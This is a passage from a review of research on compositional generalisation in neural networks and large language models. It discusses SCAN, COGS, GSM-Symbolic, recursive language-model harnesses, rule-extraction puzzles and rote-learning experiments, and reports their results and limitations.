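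SCAN also makes some designs look better than they would on other tasks. Bastings and colleagues point out that a SCAN output action depends little on the actions before it, so very simple models can do well. They propose reversing the task so that the model turns actions into commands. Li and colleagues relied on the same property when they hid the previous output from the decoder, but in ordinary writing the choice of a word often depends on the words before it. Lake doubts that syntactic attention's direct link between input and output symbols would suit many other tasks. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" would be difficult because their meaning doesn't come from the individual words.

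Li and colleagues describe their design as a way of encoding prior knowledge. Li later argued that such knowledge is necessary because his theorem requires the model's structure to match the task. But in the proof, any model that generalises counts as matching a correct solution, because its own way of solving the task is itself correct. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a standard network learning the structure during training, as Patel and colleagues' transformers apparently did when their training set contained enough verbs.

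Lake and Baroni reply instead that their transformer has no specially designed parts or built-in preferences. Their approach moves the designer's knowledge from the network to the training episodes, since someone still has to decide which words or rules should change. They argue that people have a similar reason to learn reusable skills, because people also face a constant stream of new words and situations.

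Chaabouni and colleagues modified a transformer to do better on SCAN, then trained it to translate to see whether the changes also helped there. The changes brought no clear benefit when training data was plentiful, but they improved accuracy by 14% on an English–French test designed to contain unfamiliar combinations. The researchers conclude that the kind of generalisation SCAN measures is most useful when training data is scarce or differs from the sentences a model must translate.

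## Evidence from large pretrained language models

Most of the experiments described so far depend on knowing exactly what a network was trained on. For example, "jump twice" is a held-out combination only because no training command contains it. Developers first train large language models on huge amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining, and rarely publish that text in full. For this reason, *COGITAO* (2025), a visual test of compositional generalisation, includes frontier models only as a reference point.

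The training text may contain the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Even if it doesn't, it contains most ordinary words in many contexts. English text includes phrases like "jump twice" and "run and jump", so a pretrained model doesn't have to infer from a single SCAN command that "jump" is a verb.

### What pretraining changed on SCAN and COGS

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, measured the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning T5, a transformer that Google had pretrained on English text. For comparison, they also trained the smallest version of T5 from random weights.

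| Test | Small T5, not pretrained | Small T5 | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN jump | 1.4% | 84.1% | 98.3% |
| SCAN around-right | 5.3% | 31.8% | 49.2% |
| SCAN length | 19.4% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| SCAN compound divergence, average | 0.9% | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| CFQ compound divergence, average | 21.4% | 28.0% | 40.9% |

Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words, because it gives them similar representations. That fits the embedding explanation of the jump failure. But "left" and "right" presumably have similar representations too, and the largest model still got only about half of the around-right commands correct.

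Pretraining didn't help models generalise to longer examples. It lowered the small model's score on the SCAN length split. On one CFQ split, accuracy was zero on questions longer than any in the fine-tuning set, with or without pretraining.

The results on COGS also suggest that pretraining helps more with words than with structures. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) found that pretraining raised the score of a medium-sized T5 by about 51 percentage points. A larger T5 scored 84.1%, and a multilingual version 84.6%. Five years later, the Llama and Qwen models that Fu and Liu fine-tuned scored between 81% and 84%. All of these scores are just below the 85.7% that a model would get by answering every lexical question correctly and every structural question incorrectly. We can't tell from the total scores which questions each model got wrong,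 but we would expect scores like these if the models were still failing mostly on the structural questions.

### Breaking a task into familiar pieces

Researchers can also put examples in a model's prompt without changing its weights. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) solved SCAN this way with two prompts. One contained eight examples of breaking a long command into short ones, and the other contained 14 examples of turning commands into actions. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family scored 16.7% on a compositional split with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with this method.

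SCAN was already public, so the model may have seen the test commands during pretraining. But if the model had reached 99.7% by remembering answers, the ordinary prompt should have worked too. The improvement more likely came from breaking the commands into shorter ones, a method that people had designed.

In more recent work, models learn to break problems down themselves. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that even models capable of superhuman tasks remain unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They studied harnesses, the programs around a model that control what goes into each prompt and which tools the model can use. A common type of harness puts the whole history of a task into the prompt at every step, so a long task soon produces a prompt unlike any in training.

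The harness they favour, called a Recursive Language Model, works differently:

1. It stores the long input outside the prompt.
2. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces.
3. The code sends each piece to a separate model call, which starts with an empty history.
4. The code combines the results.

Each call then receives a short, familiar kind of input, even if the task as a whole is new.

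Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with training scores. The skill also carried over to other subjects, for example from finding texts in a similar style to finding similar mathematics problems.

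Results depended on the type of harness. When the model could write code but not call other models, it did well on tasks that a program alone could solve, such as tracing paths through a graph, but struggled when each piece of text required a judgement. In a harness modelled on coding assistants, the model learned habits that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed portion of the data.

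In these experiments, the code carries out part of the compositional rule by applying the same step to ten pieces or ten thousand. The results are therefore weak evidence that the network could apply the rule internally. But the network wrote the code, so it had learned a way to divide up the task that didn't depend on length.

### Changing the content of a familiar problem

When researchers can't be sure that a question is new to a model, they can alter a known one. Some tests keep the structure and change names or numbers. Counterfactual variants keep the familiar form of a question but change a rule, for instance by asking for 27 + 35 in base nine, where the answer is 63 instead of 62. Altered logic puzzles change a small detail so that the well-known answer is wrong. A model that relies on a stored answer should do worse on the altered version.

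In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They tested 25 models on these versions.

Scores varied between versions, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range, which could mean that some of those questions were in the training text. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from training instead of reasoning.

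The variation between versions is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread would be smaller if some questions were consistently easier than others, but gaps of 12 to 15 points would still be unsurprising. Such gaps show that the models occasionally make mistakes on problems they can solve, but they don't show that the models have memorised solutions.

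The high scores on the original questions are harder to explain by chance. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so anything that made those questions slightly easier would have helped every model. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports such a difference. The altered problems tend to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets.

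Długosz and colleagues also retested 20 models with publicly available weights, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change in performance. Those eight had different weaknesses, including arithmetic and tracking which value belonged to which variable. The other 12 may still have been slightly worse on the altered problems, but the data are insufficient to show this. Even in the original experiment, the drop for GPT-4o was negligible.

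Another of the 2024 tests added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, which reduced performance by up to 65%. Slightly larger numbers can't plausibly explain a drop of that size. But this test changes more than the content of a fixed structure, because the model also has to separate relevant information from irrelevant information.

Experiments on models' internal states provide some separate evidence of memorisation. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) identified a direction in the internal state associated with reasoning. Strengthening it improved four models on both the original and the altered problems. Suppressing it hurt performance more on the altered problems, and mild suppression slightly improved scores on the originals. The models may have partly recalled answers to the original questions, or suppression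 may do more damage on harder problems, since the altered ones contain larger numbers.

*DecompSR* (2025) changed the words much more drastically. Its problems give one or more statements about the positions of objects, then ask where one object is in relation to another. One version replaces the English words with nonsense words. The prompt contains no direct translations, but it includes five examples in both English and the nonsense vocabulary, so a model can work out what the words mean.

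| Steps needed | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |

A learner that fully separated structure from words would do equally well in the English and nonsense versions once it knew the vocabulary. Both models did much worse with nonsense words even on one-step problems, so much of the difficulty may have come from working out what the words meant. For o4-mini, adding a second step reduced accuracy by 16 points in English and 13 in nonsense, so the nonsense words don't seem to have made combining steps much harder. Both models are now well behind the best current models.

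### Asking a model to write the rule

Another way to reduce the problem of contamination is to show the model every example and ask it for the rule. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses this approach with a small puzzle. Each input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, so there are 16 strings. Each output is a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and each letter controls four of the grid's 16 cells.

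The model sees all 16 pairs and writes a Python program that produces the grids. Comparing two strings that differ in only one letter shows that letter's effect.

The researchers then convert the program into a table and measure its size by counting the letters and cells in every entry. A program that has found the full rule needs eight entries, each linking one value of a letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that lists every example needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, for a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong output adds 20. The score is

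C = 100 × (320 − size) / 280,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The full rule therefore scores 100 and a lookup table scores 0.

The results below are averages over 30 puzzles of each type.

| Model | Each letter controls a row | A square block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
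| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four types have the same kind of rule, in which each letter independently controls four cells. The rule is easier to notice in some types than in others because, in text, a row is a continuous run of symbols but a column isn't. The models therefore found the rule mainly when its parts formed a familiar pattern. Even shuffling which letter controlled which row reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 89.8 to 26.5, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only about six points.

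Low scores came from two opposite kinds of program. With random cells, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct, but their average table size was 318, so they were essentially lists of the examples. GPT-4o's programs for the row puzzles were general rules nearly as compact as the true one, but they got 15.7 of the 16 grids wrong on average.

This test doesn't need a held-out set, so it doesn't matter whether the model has seen particular combinations before. It also shows the model's proposed rule. Programming skill doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because four models wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when given the rule in words.

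But a program doesn't necessarily describe how the model would produce an answer. When Xu and colleagues gave the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 eight examples and asked it for the grids of new strings, it got every row puzzle and 53% of the column puzzles right. Its programs scored only 65 on the row puzzles and 0 on the column puzzles. Across models, the two measures weren't significantly correlated. A program that lists all 16 examples is a correct answer to the task, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that the model failed to notice the rule. The conversion into a table also relies on hand-written procedures, which would be hard to extend to more complicated tasks.

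### Combining sentence structures

Natural language has rules that rearrange a whole sentence. One turns "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist", and another turns "She can swim" into "Can she swim?" In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied ten such transformations, separately and in pairs.

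The researchers first looked at how a small language model, Pythia-410M, represented sentences at different points in pretraining. The average distance between the representations of an original sentence and its transformed version grew during training and rose sharply at around step 64,000. Different transformations also formed separate clusters. The researchers interpret this as the model learning structure, but distances can also grow because the numbers in all the representations get larger. They are also inconsistent about which ability the distance relates to, linking it to next-word prediction in one place and to reasoning tasks in another.

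The second experiment tested whether a model can combine the transformations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to follow instructions such as "Transform (A)", which asks for one transformation, and "Transform (A+B)", which asks for two in a row. The model applied single transformations exactly right 96.4% of the time. The researchers then tested it on familiar pairs and two new pairs, with and without the result of the first transformation in the prompt.

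| Pair of transformations | First result not given | First result given |
|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning set | 0% | 82.7% |
| New | 0% | 4.9% |

The 0% score on new pairs is hard to interpret by itself, because the model also scored 0% on familiar ones. The second column is more informative. There, the model was given the first result and only had to apply one more transformation, which it had already practised, yet it almost always failed if the pair was new. It seems to have treated "A+B" as the name of a separate transformation rather than as two instructions. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the model may handle pairs as longer single transformations.

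The model scored 46% on new pairs without the first result under a looser measure that also counted outputs sharing most of their words with the correct answer. This isn't good evidence of partial structural knowledge, because the measure ignores word order and would count "She can swim" as correct when the answer is "Can she swim?"

The experiment used only about 500 examples of each pair and one fairly small model. It tests whether limited fine-tuning can teach a model to combine arbitrary labels, not whether a current model can follow a plain-English request to make a sentence passive and then turn it into a question.

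### Generalising from facts learned by rote

If memorising and generalising were strict opposites, drilling a model on meaningless strings should leave it unable to use them flexibly. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found otherwise with a two-stage design:

1. The model repeatedly trains on invented facts in a fixed form, such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". X is a meaningless symbol that stands for one relation, in this case "mother".
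2. The model briefly trains on some of these facts in ordinary language, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" with the answer "Cody Ross".

The researchers then ask about the remaining facts and try new wordings and other languages. The table shows results for a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights that had memorised 100 facts about one relation, between books and their authors.

| Passes in stage 1 | Facts used in stage 2 | Accuracy with the stage 2 wording | Accuracy with new wordings |
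|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% |

After six passes, the model could recall every fact when it saw the symbol, but further repetition still improved its answers to new wordings. Just one fact in ordinary language then gave it access to most of the others, although this took eight passes in stage 2 instead of one. The general effect appeared in all eight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights.

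The model couldn't generalise in this way when it memorised only pairs of names, without the symbol between them. During stage 2, its representation of the symbol became more similar to its representations of questions about the same relation, but not to those of unrelated questions. The model apparently learned what the symbol meant and could then use all the facts stored with it.

This result fits the distinction between storing whole examples and storing reusable parts. Any learner has to memorise who Gene Finley's mother is. But the repeated symbol gives all facts about one relation a common structure, and pretraining had already taught the model how English expresses that relation. The model therefore memorised the content and reused structures it already had. The experiment doesn't show that a network without pretraining could learn the facts this way.

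The benefits for reasoning were smaller. In one test, the model memorised who was whose mother, then learned where people had studied, and had to combine the two. Its accuracy was 14% after 0, 5, 10 or 15 passes through the first set of facts and 36% after 20. When both facts were in the prompt, it reached 95%. As in other two-hop experiments, the model was far better at combining facts in its prompt than facts stored in its weights.

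Wu and colleagues also point out a risk. After a model had memorised 100 mother-child pairs, they fine-tuned it on 50 false statements that one person in a pair was abusing the other. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs while still answering the original questions correctly.

### What frontier results imply

Zhang and colleagues note that language models can already solve some tasks at a superhuman level. When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, a lookup table of complete examples can't explain its success, because there was no solution to store.

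A model's new solution to a problem doesn't show how the model represents the subject. A new mathematical proof, for example, can combine memorised theorems and familiar techniques in an original way, and a model may need many attempts to find a combination that works.

A model that separates structure from content in one field may not do so in others. Llama 3 models have attention heads that represent abstract patterns, but one Llama 3 model predicted program outputs much better after training on other programs for the same problems.

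Failures on altered puzzles are equally limited evidence. A model that gives the usual answer to a changed brainteaser may have memorised the original whole because it appears often in ordinary text, but the same model may use general rules for arithmetic, grammar or less famous puzzles. A failure may also come from misreading the question, a calculation error or a distracting clause.
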